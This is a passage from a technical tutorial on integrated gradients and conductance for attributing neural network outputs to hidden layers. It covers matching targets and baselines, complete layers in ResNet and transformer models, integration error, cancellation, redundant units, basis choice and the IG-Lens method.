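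Targets can change between experiments. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) used the top class's logit as the target for the convolutional network ResNet-50, but its softmax probability for a vision transformer. All layers within each network share a target, but the two networks' totals are in different units.

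"The top logit" is ambiguous. Suppose that between the baseline and the actual input, class A's logit rises from 1 to 5 while class B's falls from 2 to 0. If the target is class A, the total is 4. If the code takes whichever logit is largest at each point on the line, the target goes from 2 to 5 and the total is 3. The analyst should choose the class once, at the actual input, and use it at every step and every layer.

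### Use the same baseline

Suppose $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x + 1)$ and $F = 2h$, with input $x = 3$ and baseline $x' = 0$. The hidden unit rises from 1 to 4 and $F$ rises from 2 to 8, so the attributions at each layer should total 6. If the analyst sets the hidden baseline to zero instead of $h(x') = 1$, the hidden unit's attribution is $2 \times 4 = 8$. This correctly measures the change in $F$ from $h = 0$, but the baseline input doesn't produce that activation.

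The safe way to set a hidden layer's baseline is to run the network on the input baseline $x'$ and record the layer's activations. Some people use zero instead because it is often the baseline at the input, and Melander and colleagues usually use it for images when they multiply a hidden unit's activation by its gradient. A hidden baseline of zero matches the input calculation only if the baseline image sets every unit in the layer to zero, and the constants that most layers add to their weighted sums usually prevent this.

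Image preprocessing can cause a similar mistake at the input. Many pipelines subtract an average colour before the image reaches the network, so an all-zero input is a grey image rather than a black one. The zero baseline in Miglani and colleagues' experiments, for example, is grey. If the input-layer run started from black and the hidden-layer run started from grey, their attributions would account for different changes in the network's output.

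A baseline mismatch can reverse the signs of attributions. In *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026) compared a black baseline with grey, white and average-image baselines in a network that recognises handwritten digits. They studied the paths from one hidden unit to the output, where a path passes through one unit per layer. The ranking of the strongest paths changed little, and on most images nearly all of them kept their signs. But almost every path changed sign on a few images, where the hidden unit's activation lay between its values at the two baselines. For example, if a unit's activation is 2 for the image, 1 for black and 3 for grey, the change from baseline is positive for black and negative for grey, so the unit's attribution changes sign even if the gradient stays the same.

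### Make sure that no route goes round the layer

The proof that hidden attributions have the same total as input attributions assumed that the target depends on the input only through the hidden layer, $F(x) = g(h(x))$. Many modern networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it and add it back afterwards. Here is a minimal example:

$$m = \tfrac12\mathrm{ReLU}(x), \qquad s = x + m, \qquad F = s .$$

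As $x$ goes from 0 to 4, $m$ rises to 2 and $s$ rises to 6. Unit $s$ gets an attribution of 6, which is the whole change in the target. Unit $m$ gets 2, because the skip connection carries the other 4. Both calculations are correct, but only $s$ is a complete layer, meaning a set of units that every path from input to output passes through.

Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this rule. They define a path's contribution as the product of the slopes along it and the rate at which its input feature changes, integrated over the line from baseline to input. The contributions of all paths through a hidden unit sum to that unit's conductance, and those of all paths in the network sum to $F(x) - F(x')$. A set of units therefore has the right total if every path passes through exactly one of them. In the example, the path through $m$ contributes 2 and the direct path contributes 4. Adding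 $m$ and the skip connection gives 6, while adding $m$ and $s$ gives 8 because it counts the path through $m$ twice.

A layer's total can match even when the layer is incomplete. In the earlier example $F = h \cdot x$ with $h = x$, the target rises from 0 to 1 and part of the effect bypasses $h$, yet Captum's straight-path method gives $h$ an attribution of exactly 1. A more reliable test is to record the layer's activations for $x$, run the network on an unrelated input, and overwrite the layer with the recorded values. If the layer is complete, the target must equal $F(x)$. For $m$, running the network on $x = 10$ and overwriting $m$ with 2 gives 12 instead of 6, which reveals the skip connection. In a deterministic network, a few unrelated inputs are usually enough to reveal a bypass.

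### Complete layers in a transformer

A transformer is a stack of blocks. Each block contains an attention layer, which moves information between positions in a sequence, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small feedforward network that processes each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream, so each has a skip connection around it.

In each of the 12 blocks of ViT-B, a vision transformer, Melander and colleagues computed contributions inside the attention layer, inside the MLP, and in the residual stream at the end of the block. In a note on completeness, they point out that the contributions inside the attention layer and the MLP don't add up to the full change in the output, because the residual stream carries information past both. Consistent with this explanation, switching off a whole MLP or attention layer in one block lowered performance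 by only about 10% in their ablations.

How much the total falls short depends on the block. Liu and colleagues analysed a similar vision transformer and sorted its paths by whether they passed through an attention head (one of an attention layer's parallel units) at two chosen blocks. For images of pill bottles, nearly all of the output came through paths that bypassed the heads of both block 1 and block 10, although these paths could still use MLPs and the heads of other blocks. Paths through the heads of block 5 carried a large share. Even with perfect integration, the gap between the heads' total and the input total would be large at block 10 and smaller at block 5.

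The residual stream after a block is a complete layer if every position is included. A single position may not be enough, because later attention layers can copy information from one position to another. Suppose the stream holds one number at each of two positions, and the first rises from 0 to 1 while the second rises from 0 to 3. A later attention layer adds the second number to the first, and the target is the sum. The target rises by 4, but the attribution at the first position accounts for only 1 of that. In a language model, the stream at the final position is complete by itself only after the last attention layer, when no more information can arrive from other positions.

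Networks with parallel branches need the same care. Each module in the Inception image classifiers runs several branches side by side and then joins their outputs. The joined output is complete, but a single branch leaves out whatever passes through the others.

### Measure the numerical error

Once the target, baseline and layer are right, any remaining gap between the net total and the change in the target comes from replacing the integral with a sum. For IG at the input, the estimated attributions add up to a sum of the target's slope at points along the line, and the exact integral of that slope is $F(x) - F(x')$. The gap is therefore exactly the error of this one-dimensional sum. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026), a paper on networks for graph data, proves this for functions with continuous gradients.

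Take $F = x^2$ with baseline 0 and input 1. The exact total is 1. If the sum uses the gradient at the end of each of $m$ steps, it gives $1 + 1/m$, which is 1.10 with 10 steps and 1.05 with 20. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) gives a bound for this rule:

$$\text{error} \le \frac{L\,\lVert x - x'\rVert^2}{2m},$$

where $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change along the line. Here $L = 2$ and the distance is 1, so the bound is $1/m$, the actual error. Doubling the number of steps halves it. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) reports the same pattern for a variant of IG on synthetic data with 100 features, where the relative gap roughly halved with each doubling.

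The bound doesn't cover ReLU networks, whose gradients jump at kinks. The error still shrinks with more steps, but not steadily. For the target $T$ of the previous section, conductance with end-of-step gradients gives these totals:

| Steps | Net total | Gap from the true change of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 2.125 | 0.125 |
| 32 | 2.125 | 0.125 |
| 64 | 2.031 | 0.031 |

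The gap depends on where the outer ReLU's switching point falls between two grid points, so doubling the number of steps once can leave it unchanged. If the gap stays the same over several doublings, the cause is probably a missing route or a mismatched baseline. In the skip-connection example, the total at $m$ stays 4 short of the change in the target however many steps the analyst uses. Both this shortfall and numerical error appear in Captum's convergence delta, so a single value isn't enough to tell them apart.

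A small gap doesn't guarantee accurate individual attributions either, because their errors can cancel. For $F = x_1^2 - x_2^2$, with both features moving from 0 to 1, the exact attributions are 1 and −1. With four steps and gradients taken at the end of each step, the estimates are 1.25 and −1.25. Their sum is still 0, so the gap is zero even though each estimate is off by 0.25.

Comparing the attributions from $m$ steps with those from $2m$ steps reveals this error. *GNN-VIEW* (2026), which explains graph-based models of the Earth system, uses this comparison and also the completeness gap as a percentage of the change in the prediction. It measures agreement by correlation, which would miss the error in this example. Doubling the steps changes the estimates to 1.125 and −1.125, but they still correlate perfectly with the earlier ones. It's better to compare the values themselves. The percentage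 also becomes useless when the target barely changes, so the analyst should look at the absolute gap too.

### How many steps are enough

The range of 20 to 300 steps from Sundararajan and colleagues is a reasonable starting point, but the number of steps varies widely in more recent work.

For Liu and colleagues' digit classifier, the completeness gap was below 1% of the output change even with 8 steps, the fewest they tried. They used 64 so that the contributions of individual paths would also settle. Their vision transformer needed more steps. For the pill bottle class, the gap was 1.8% with 128 steps, 0.9% with 256 and 0.2% with 512. Across the four classes they analysed, the gap at 512 steps ranged from 0.05% to 1.1%. These are gaps in class averages, where errors of opposite sign on different images can cancel, so the gap for a single image may be larger.

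Language models often need several hundred steps. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) reports results for nine step counts between 100 and 1,500 on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The gap changed little beyond about 500 steps for Falcon, Llama and Mistral. It took more steps to settle for Qwen, and the main experiments used 1,000 for that model.

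The number of points can also vary within one study. The final calculation in *XU-RS* (2026), a paper on uncertainty in language models, used 512 points for 123 of its reference inputs and 2,048 for the other five. Not counting diagnostic runs, this took 28% of the points needed to use 2,048 for every reference input. According to the paper, nobody ran that uniform version to compare the accuracy.

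Researchers often use fewer integration steps to save compute. *GNN-VIEW* suggests 8 steps for interactive use on a local graphics processor. Melander and colleagues used 10 steps for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, which took 4.1 hours for 16 layers of ResNet-50. With 100 steps, the same job would take nearly two days.

No fixed number of steps suits every network, so the practical approach is to set a tolerance for the gap and add steps until each layer meets it. Each layer should be checked separately because the same number of steps can give different errors at the input and at a hidden layer. The tolerance should depend on the comparison. A gap of 5% of a total of 7 is 0.35, which doesn't matter when comparing attributions of 9 and −2 but could reverse the order of two units with attributions of 0.4 and 0.3.

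### Flat stretches of the path

A network's output often rises quickly near the baseline and then levels off, as it did for the fireboat photograph. Miglani and colleagues tested whether the flat stretch adds much to the attributions, using 2,500 ImageNet images and three image classifiers, with the labelled class's logit as the target and 200 steps. They found the first point $\alpha^*$ at which the logit had completed 90% of its change, then computed IG separately for the stretches before and after it.

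By completeness, the attributions from the late stretch sum to only 10% of the change. Yet their absolute total, which ignores signs, was on average about two times that of the early stretch:

| Network | Average $\alpha^*$ (90%) | Late/early absolute total, split at 90% | Late/early absolute total, split at 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.54 | 1.60 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.82 | 1.07 |
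| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.82 | 0.80 |

This is possible because positive and negative attributions cancel. While the logit stays flat, some pixels push it up and others push it down by about the same amount, and both sets of attributions keep growing in magnitude. In Inception-v3, the part of the path that covers the last 1% of the logit's change has a larger total of absolute attributions than all of the path before it.

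The late attributions also have a different pattern from the early ones. In Inception-v3, the cosine similarity between the two was 0.26, where 1 would mean identical patterns. The similarity to ordinary IG was 0.88 for the late attributions and 0.63 for the early ones, so the flat stretch dominates ordinary IG. Miglani and colleagues suggest also computing "Split IG", which keeps only the early stretch. They tested how well each method ranked pixels by removing the highest- and lowest-ranked ones and comparing the outputs. Split IG did better, scoring 0.28 for Inception-v3 against 0.25 for ordinary IG. The improvement is modest, and the test relies on unnatural images with some pixels set to zero.

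They also recommend plotting the output along the path, which takes almost no extra computation because the IG calculation already evaluates the network at these points. Where the plot is flat, the individual attributions may still be changing, so that stretch may still need many steps.

Stopping the input path early at some $\alpha$ requires stopping the hidden-layer path at the same $\alpha$. Conductance uses the hidden activations that the input line produces, so the totals up to any $\alpha$ agree at both layers. Straight-path layer IG guarantees agreement only over the full path. For $T$ at $\alpha = \tfrac12$, the output is 1 on the actual path but still 0 on the straight path between the hidden activations. Stopping there gives totals of 1 at the input and 0 at the hidden layer, although the full paths both give 2.

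### Why totals of successive layers don't add

Even when every layer passes these checks, adding their totals doesn't show how much the layers contribute together, because the sum counts the same change once per layer. In the small network, the target rises by 7, but the input and hidden-layer totals add up to 7 + 7 = 14. In Liu and colleagues' terms, every path passes through both layers, so its contribution appears in both totals. With 12 complete layers, the sum would be 12 times the actual change.

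Complete layers can't be ranked by their net totals, because these are all equal. Attributions for individual components can be added and compared as long as no path goes through more than one of the components. The heads of one attention layer meet this condition, and their attributions plus that of the skip connection around them add up to the full change in the output. The MLPs in blocks 3 and 9 don't meet it, because some paths go through both.

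### IG-Lens: dividing a change in probability among depths

Sometimes the question really is at what depth a prediction forms. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, proposes a method for language models that divides the probability of a predicted token (a word or piece of a word) among depths so that the parts do add up. It builds on the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's final normalisation and output layer to an intermediate hidden vector, as if the remaining blocks did not exist. For a hidden vector $v$ and a target token $y$, the reading is

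$$f(v) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\mathrm{head}(\mathrm{norm}(v))\big)_y .$$

Let $v_1, \ldots, v_k$ be the vectors at one position after a chosen series of layers, ending with the last, and let $v_0$ be a baseline vector. IG-Lens applies IG to $f$ along the straight line from each vector to the next:

$$A_j = \int_0^1 \nabla f\big(v_{j-1} + \alpha(v_j - v_{j-1})\big)\cdot(v_j - v_{j-1})\,d\alpha = f(v_j) - f(v_{j-1}).$$

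The second equality follows from completeness on a single segment. When we add the segments, each intermediate value of $f$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is $f(v_k) - f(v_0)$.

The default estimate does not use gradients. It places points along each segment and adds the observed changes in $f$ from one point to the next. The intermediate values cancel again, so the sum is $f(v_j) - f(v_{j-1})$ for any number of steps. If $f$ is 0.01 at the baseline and 0.10, 0.60 and 0.95 at three layers, the layers get 0.09, 0.50 and 0.35, which sum to 0.94. Nguyen contrasts this with the logit lens, which gives only a level at each layer, but subtracting successive logit-lens readings produces the same numbers. The integral would matter only for dividing a segment's change among the coordinates of the hidden vector.

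Nguyen illustrates the method on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta, with the question "What is the capital of Vietnam?" and the answer "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi." The model splits "Hanoi" into two tokens. The values for layer 16 below are what remains after subtracting the other layers from the reported sum:

| Token | Layer 12 | Layer 13 | Layer 14 | Layer 15 | Layer 16 | Sum |
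|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | 0.959 | 0.033 | −0.081 | 0.080 | 0.009 | 1.000 |
| Vietnam | 0.504 | 0.041 | 0.144 | 0.192 | 0.119 | 1.000 |
| is | 0.029 | 0.753 | 0.188 | 0.025 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| H | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.704 | 0.277 | 0.984 |
| anoi | 0.025 | 0.015 | 0.180 | 0.190 | 0.590 | 1.000 |

The pieces of "Hanoi" become readable late, whereas "capital" is already readable at layer 12. But layer 12 is the first in the series, so its value includes everything from the baseline up to that point. The 0.959 for "capital" may have come from layer 5 or layer 10. Adding earlier layers to the series would divide that value among them, and Nguyen notes that the values depend on which layers are chosen.

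These totals don't automatically match those of input IG, because the baseline $v_0$ is an average of hidden vectors over the sequence, not the activations that a baseline input produces. To make the totals agree, an analyst could set $v_0$ to the final hidden vector for the baseline input $x'$, so that $f(v_0) = F(x')$, and use the same token's probability as the target in both calculations.

The method also omits a layer's effects through later blocks. Suppose a residual stream has two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, and the output layer reads only $b$. Block 1 writes 5 into $a$, and block 2 copies $a$ into $b$. If the target is the output layer's reading of $b$, its value is 0 before block 1, 0 after block 1 and 5 after block 2. The method therefore attributes all 5 to block 2, although the output would be 0 without block 1. Conductance in the stream after block 1 attributes the full 5 to $a$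 because it includes the effect through block 2. Nguyen acknowledges this omission and describes the result as what the output layer can read from one layer beyond what it could read from the previous layer.

The conductances within any one complete layer sum to the full change in the prediction, as Dhamdhere and colleagues proved. The paper incorrectly lists conductance as a method without this property, on the grounds that each layer has its own baseline. But the hidden baselines all come from the same baseline input. The total differs only if you add conductances from several layers together.

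We don't yet know whether the depths that IG-Lens picks out matter to the model. Nguyen verified that the sums are exact, but the differences between successive readings in any series would pass that check. The paper proposes a stronger test, in which individual layers are switched off or replaced to see whether the probability falls most at the depth where IG-Lens places the prediction. It reports no results from this test.

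## Why single attributions differ in size when the totals agree

Even with the target, baseline and layer all matched, the small network's attributions are 2 and 5 for the inputs and 9 and −2 for the hidden units, although both pairs total 7. Single attributions can differ like this because one layer has more units, positive and negative values cancel more in one layer, several units carry the same signal, or a layer's axes are arbitrary. None of these causes means that one layer's units matter more than another's.

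### More units, smaller shares

Suppose an image classifier's logit rises by 10 between the baseline and the input. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the average attribution at the input is 10/150,528, or about 0.000066. Near its output, the convolutional network ResNet-50 averages each channel over the image, which leaves 2,048 numbers. The average attribution there is 10/2,048, or about 0.0049. This is about 74 times larger only because the same total is divided among fewer units.

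The averaging step shows why this ratio isn't evidence of importance. Before averaging, each channel has 49 units, one for each position in a 7 by 7 grid. The gradient at each unit is 1/49 of the gradient at their average, so if the averaged channel has an attribution of 0.98, the 49 units together also have 0.98, or a mean of 0.02 each. The averaged channel's attribution is 49 times that mean, although the channel is no more important after averaging.

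The ratio also depends on what counts as a unit. Adding the attributions of each pixel's three colour values gives 50,176 pixel attributions with an average of 0.0002, and the ratio to the pooled channels falls from 74 to 24.5. An analyst should therefore choose the groups before comparing single values, for example whole pixels at the input and whole channels at the hidden layer.

### Positive and negative values that cancel

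Let $P$ be the sum of a layer's positive attributions and $Q$ the absolute value of the sum of its negative ones. Completeness fixes the net total, $P - Q$, but puts no upper limit on the absolute total, $P + Q$. In the small network, $P = 7$ and $Q = 0$ for the inputs, and $P = 9$ and $Q = 2$ for the hidden units, so the net total is 7 in both layers but the absolute totals are 7 and 11.

This is how $h_1$ can have an attribution of 9 when the target rises by only 7. In a complete layer, one attribution can be larger than the total only if at least one other has the opposite sign.

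Liu and colleagues measure cancellation as the absolute total divided by the size of the net total. This ratio is 1 for the small network's inputs and 11/7, or about 1.6, for its hidden units. *READ* (2026), which explains the predictions of video models, inverts the ratio, so that 1 means full agreement and 0 means complete cancellation. The method needs this measure because a location in a video can score low either because no block of the network gives it any evidence or because different blocks give it evidence that cancels. A channel's total can be near zero for the same two reasons.

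The amount of cancellation depends on how finely the analyst divides the attributions. Splitting an attribution into parts can raise the absolute total but never lower it, since $|a + b| \le |a| + |b|$. When Liu and colleagues divided a hidden unit's contribution among paths instead of single connections, the net contribution stayed the same but the cancellation ratio was about three times as large. Comparing the absolute total over single colour values with the total over whole channels also mixes two levels of detail.

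Cancellation can be far stronger in transformers than in the small network. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) attributes transformer predictions to components throughout the model. For the median prediction of one model, the opposing attributions were 20 times as large as the net, as when roughly +21 and −20 sum to 1. Across 18 models, the figure was 7 times.

With that much cancellation, it's hard to say how many components a prediction depends on. A common approach is to count how many of the largest attributions it takes to reach 90% of the total. In *Through the Looking Glass*, this takes tens of components if the total is the net sum, and tens of thousands if it is the sum of absolute values. Changing which total was used affected the count more than switching between any of the models. Confident predictions also needed fewer components.

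The small network shows how this can distort a comparison between layers. At the hidden layer, 90% of the net total is 6.3, which $h_1$ alone exceeds, but 90% of the absolute total is 9.9, which takes both units to reach. The input layer needs both features under either rule. The hidden layer therefore looks more concentrated than the input when measured against the net total, and equally concentrated when measured against the absolute total.

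### Units that carry the same signal

If we replace $h_1$ with two identical copies, each with an outgoing weight of 1.5 instead of 3, the network computes the same function, but the attribution of 9 splits into 4.5 and 4.5. With ten copies, each copy's attribution is 0.9, and $h_2$'s attribution of −2 is now the largest in absolute value. Anyone who looked only at the largest attribution would misjudge $h_1$'s signal, which still contributes 9 in total.

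The copies' attributions needn't be equal. Outgoing weights of 5 and −2 also add up to 3, and they give the copies attributions of 15 and −6. The sum of the layer's absolute attributions rises from 11 to 23, though the function hasn't changed. Some of the cancellation in a large network may likewise occur between units that carry nearly the same signal.

Correcting for the number of units doesn't remove the effect. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) proposes a measure of how widely a network spreads its computation. It squares each unit's contribution, converts the squares to shares that sum to 1, computes their entropy and divides by the largest entropy possible for that number of units. The result is 0 if one unit makes the entire contribution and 1 if all contribute equally. For the small network's hidden layer, it rises from 0.27 to 0.85 when $h_1$ is split evenly into two copies.

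Trained networks differ in how redundant they are. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that a few filters accounted for each prediction of their image classifier, while a relatively large number influenced every prediction of their sentiment classifier, which they describe as redundant. To look for duplicates, an analyst can correlate the units' activations over many inputs, then add the attributions of units whose activations rise and fall together. The group's attributions sum to 9 however the network divides the outgoing weight among the copies.

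Inputs can contain duplicates too. If someone doubles the width and height of a picture by copying each pixel into a block of four, and the network begins by averaging each block, each copy gets a quarter of the original pixel's attribution.

### The choice of axes

A layer's activations form a vector, and its units are the axes along which the network happens to write that vector down. Turning the small network's hidden axes by 45 degrees gives two new coordinates:

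$$u = \frac{h_1 + h_2}{\sqrt2}, \qquad v = \frac{h_2 - h_1}{\sqrt2}, \qquad F = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,u - \frac{5}{\sqrt2}\,v .$$

The last equation is $F = 3h_1 - 2h_2$ written in the new coordinates. At the input, $u = 4/\sqrt2$ and $v = -2/\sqrt2$, and both are 0 at the baseline (0, 0). Multiplying each change by its weight gives attributions of 2 for $u$ and 5 for $v$. The total is still 7, but the two attributions no longer partly cancel each other.

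The new values equal the input attributions because the coordinates $u$ and $v$ are $x_1$ and $x_2$ multiplied by constants. Along the path from the baseline, both ReLUs return their arguments unchanged, so $h_1 + h_2 = 2x_1$ and $h_2 - h_1 = -2x_2$. In this example, the choice of axes accounts for the whole difference between the input attributions of 2 and 5 and the hidden-layer attributions of 9 and −2.

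At other angles, the total of 7 is split differently between the axes. If one axis points in the direction of the output weights, (3, −2), it gets all 7 and the other gets 0. A single axis can have any attribution between about −2.2 and 9.2, depending on its direction. An analyst who could choose the axes could therefore make the layer look as concentrated as they wanted.

How free that choice is depends on the operations around the layer. The part of the small network above $h$ is linear, so its weights can be changed to compensate for the rotation. But the ReLU that produces $h_1$ and $h_2$ acts on each unit separately, which makes the original axes what interpretability researchers call a privileged basis. The axes of a transformer's residual stream are much less privileged. Blocks write to the stream by adding vectors and read from it through weight matrices, so the model could use rotated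 axes throughout and compute nearly the same thing.

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measured how much this can matter. They gave the language model Llama 3.1 8B pairs of sentence openings such as "The parents" and "The parent", using one as the baseline for the other. The target was the difference between the logits of the two verb forms, here "are" and "is". They ranked units by IG along a straight path between the hidden activations and kept the top ones. They then set all other units of that type to their average activation and checked how much of the target remained. Preserving the target equally well took about 100 times fewer units with the activations inside the MLPs than with the MLPs' outputs. The factor was similar in Gemma 2 2B, a smaller model.

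An MLP's output is a weighted sum of its activations, so either complete method gives a block's activations and outputs the same total attribution. The number of units can't explain why the activations do better either, because an MLP has more activations than outputs, which would tend to spread the attributions more thinly. Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the activations do better because they have a privileged basis, and the results fit this explanation.

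Randomly rotating a hidden layer's axes would be a useful test, and with conductance it doesn't require a new network. At each step along the path, the analyst multiplies the recorded gradient vector and the change in activations by the same rotation matrix, then multiplies the two results coordinate by coordinate as usual. The net total stays the same because rotations preserve dot products. If the attributions are about as concentrated as before, the original axes are no more meaningful than random ones, and the size of a single unit's attribution means little.

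### Rescaling a unit makes no difference

The scale of a unit's activation, by contrast, doesn't affect its attribution, because a smaller gradient cancels the larger change in activation. If $h_1$ had 10 times the activation and a tenth of the outgoing weight, its attribution would still be $30 \times 0.3 = 9$. Likewise, if a network receives colour values from 0 to 255 and first divides them by 255, instead of receiving values from 0 to 1, the input attributions stay the same because each change is 255 times larger and each gradient is 255 times smaller.

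Raw gradients and internal influence depend on the scale of a unit's activations, and Shrikumar and colleagues give this as the reason internal influence can produce poor results in practice. IG attributions do not depend on that scale if the software multiplies each gradient by the change in activation, so IG is better suited to comparing units. Two layers can then have comparable attributions even if their activations differ in scale by a factor of a thousand.

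Software functions with the same name can differ in whether they multiply gradients by activations. Unlike Captum's `InternalInfluence`, the class of the same name in TruLens, another explanation library, does this by default. TruLens' *Attribution Methods* describes the setting, `multiply_activation`, as converting the result from "influence space" to "attribution space". With gradients averaged along the input path, the small network's hidden units get 3 and −2 in Captum and should get 9 and −2 in TruLens.

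Some methods multiply by the change in activation but still differ from conductance. Arora and colleagues point out that recent benchmarks for language models don't use conductance. One popular alternative, which they call IG-inputs, averages a unit's gradient along the input path and multiplies the average by the unit's whole change in activation. The average gives every part of the path equal weight, even where the activation doesn't change. For the target $T$ used earlier, with baseline (0, 1), IG-inputs gives $2 \times 2 = 4$ for $h_1$ and $-\tfrac43 \times 1 = -\tfrac43$ for $h_2$, while conductance gives 4 and −2. The values for $h_2$ differ because the average includes an early stretch where the gradient is 0, before the unit starts to rise. The IG-inputs values sum to 8/3, although the target rises by 2.

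### How attributions change with depth in ResNet-50

In their 10-step run of ResNet-50 on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Melander and colleagues summed each channel's attributions to the top logit over all positions in the image. They then computed the Hoyer index, which measures concentration from 0, when all channels have attributions of the same size, to 1, when one channel has all the attribution.

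The index rose with depth, so the later layers relied on a smaller share of their channels for each prediction. At every layer it was higher for attributions than for activations, which means many channels were active but had little effect on the target. The pattern was similar when the target was the difference between the top two classes instead of the top logit.

Melander and colleagues also summed the positive and negative attributions over the image separately for each channel. In early layers, channels with large positive sums also had large negative sums, but this correlation weakened steadily with depth. As a possible explanation, they suggest that early channels detect edges and textures, which are similar at neighbouring positions, and that contributing with both signs removes this redundancy, as retinal cells do by responding in opposite ways to the centre and surround of a spot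 of light.

Adding attributions over positions can hide how strongly a channel affects the target at particular positions. An early channel might have attributions totaling +50 at some positions and −48 at others, which leaves a total of 2. It therefore makes sense to sum the absolute values both before and after adding over positions. Adding over positions should hide less in later layers, where channels lean more towards one sign.

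Measuring cancellation requires the ratio of the absolute total to the net total at each layer, because a weaker correlation between the sizes of the positive and negative sums doesn't prove that there is less cancellation. Suppose four channels have positive sums of 5, 6, 5 and 6 and negative sums of −5, −5, −6 and −6. The sizes are uncorrelated, yet the net total is zero. If three channels instead have positive sums of 10, 20 and 30 and negative sums of −1, −2 and −3, the sizes are perfectly correlated, but the absolute total is only about 1.2 times the net total.

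Channels that each contribute with a single sign can also cancel one another. In the sentiment classifier of Dhamdhere and colleagues, almost all of the 256 filters contributed to either positive or negative sentiment, but not both, across about 4,000 examples. Dhamdhere and colleagues also switched off the filters one at a time on 100 inputs. For most inputs, the sum of the resulting changes in the score was far smaller than the sum of their absolute values, so the filters' effects largely cancelled.

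These results also don't show that units in later layers matter more, because the Hoyer index describes how a layer's attributions are distributed, and multiplying them all by 10 would not change it. With only 10 integration steps, the numerical error could also differ between layers, so small differences between neighbouring layers may not mean much.

### Other networks and other measures

The steady rise in concentration may be particular to networks like ResNet-50. In the vision transformer ViT-B, Melander and colleagues found that concentration fell with depth and then rose in the attention layers, the MLPs and the residual stream. (They call this pattern an "inverted U", but it is an upright U.) The MLP attributions came close to maximum concentration near the end and then spread out again in the last block.

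Grouping units also affected how concentrated the attributions appeared. When Melander and colleagues added up the attributions within each of ViT-B's 12 attention heads per block, the totals were only slightly more concentrated than those of 12 random groups, because the few dimensions with large attributions were scattered over many heads. An analyst who compared only heads would therefore conclude that attributions were spread widely across attention and miss the much greater concentration in single dimensions.

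In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found the largest attributions in different layers depending on which internal values they attributed to. They counted how many of the top 100, 1,000 and 10,000 units came from each layer. The top units were spread fairly evenly over the model's depth for MLP activations, but were heavily concentrated in the last two layers for MLP outputs. In the residual stream they tended to be in the later layers, and for attention outputs a few scattered layers had unusually high values. Whether a language model's last layers appear to contribute most to its output could therefore depend on whether someone measures the MLPs before or after their final weight matrix.

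*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small number of layers had most of the total attribution across all the models and tasks it studied. It uses attribution patching, which estimates from a single gradient how the output would change if someone replaced an activation. To measure concentration, it adds the scores in each layer and computes the entropy of the layers' shares. This result doesn't contradict the even spread that Arora and colleagues found for MLP activations, because the models, units and attribution methods all differ.

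How concentrated an attribution map appears also depends on the measure used. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) compares several concentration measures on input attribution maps and finds that they disagree. It also points out that they depend only on the values in the map, not on where those values lie. A map that puts all its weight on a few background pixels can therefore be just as concentrated as one that puts it on the object. For the same reason, concentrated attributions in a hidden layer don't necessarily mean that the network relies on sensible features.

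### Finding the cause

Several causes can act at once, so it's worth running more than one of these checks. The checks assume that the analyst has already ruled out an incomplete layer or a mismatched baseline, either of which would usually make the net totals differ.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The average attribution is much smaller at one layer | That layer has more units | Multiply each average by the number of units and see whether the totals agree |
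| One unit's attribution is larger than the whole change in the target | Other units have the opposite sign | Divide the absolute total by the size of the net total at each layer |
| A channel's total is close to zero | The channel has no effect, or its effects at different positions cancel | Compute the channel's absolute total before adding over positions |
| Many units have similar small attributions and none stands out | Several units carry the same signal | Correlate activations over many inputs and add the attributions of units that move together |
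| An MLP's activations have a few large attributions but its outputs do not | The outputs have arbitrary axes | Apply a random rotation to the gradients and activation changes, then compare the concentration |
| Two analyses of the same layer find very different numbers of important units | One used the net total and the other the absolute total | Recount with both |
| Values change when someone rescales a unit and its outgoing weights to compensate | The software returns gradients or internal influence | Check whether the code multiplies by the change in activation |
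| Attributions include the change in activation but miss the change in the target, even with many steps | The method multiplies an average gradient by the whole change, as IG-inputs does | Recompute with conductance |

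## Tracing hidden-unit attributions back to input features

Conductance gives $h_1$ an attribution of 9 in the small network, but an analyst can't tell from that number which input features the unit responded to. The input attributions don't show this either, because each one combines the effects of both hidden units. Conductance is a sum over input features, so keeping its terms separate gives one number for each pair of feature and unit. Adding these numbers over features gives exactly each unit's conductance, and adding them over units gives exactly each feature's input attribution. Computing the numbers for every pair takes too much computation in a large network, so practical methods compute only some of them or approximate them.

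### The table of features and units

The part of feature $i$'s attribution that flows through hidden unit $j$ is

$$C_{ij} = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial g}{\partial h_j}\big(h(\gamma(\alpha))\big)\,\frac{\partial h_j}{\partial x_i}\big(\gamma(\alpha)\big)\,d\alpha ,$$

where $\gamma(\alpha)$ is again the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way from baseline to input. The formula multiplies how far the feature moves by how strongly the target responds to the unit and how strongly the unit responds to the feature.

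In the small network, all these slopes are constant between the baseline (0, 0) and the input (2, 1). Feature $x_1$ increases by 2, $h_2$ rises by 1 for each unit of $x_1$, and $F$ falls by 2 for each unit of $h_2$. The attribution of $x_1$ through $h_2$ is therefore 2 × 1 × (−2) = −4.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through $h_1$ | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Through $h_2$ | −4 | 2 | −2 |
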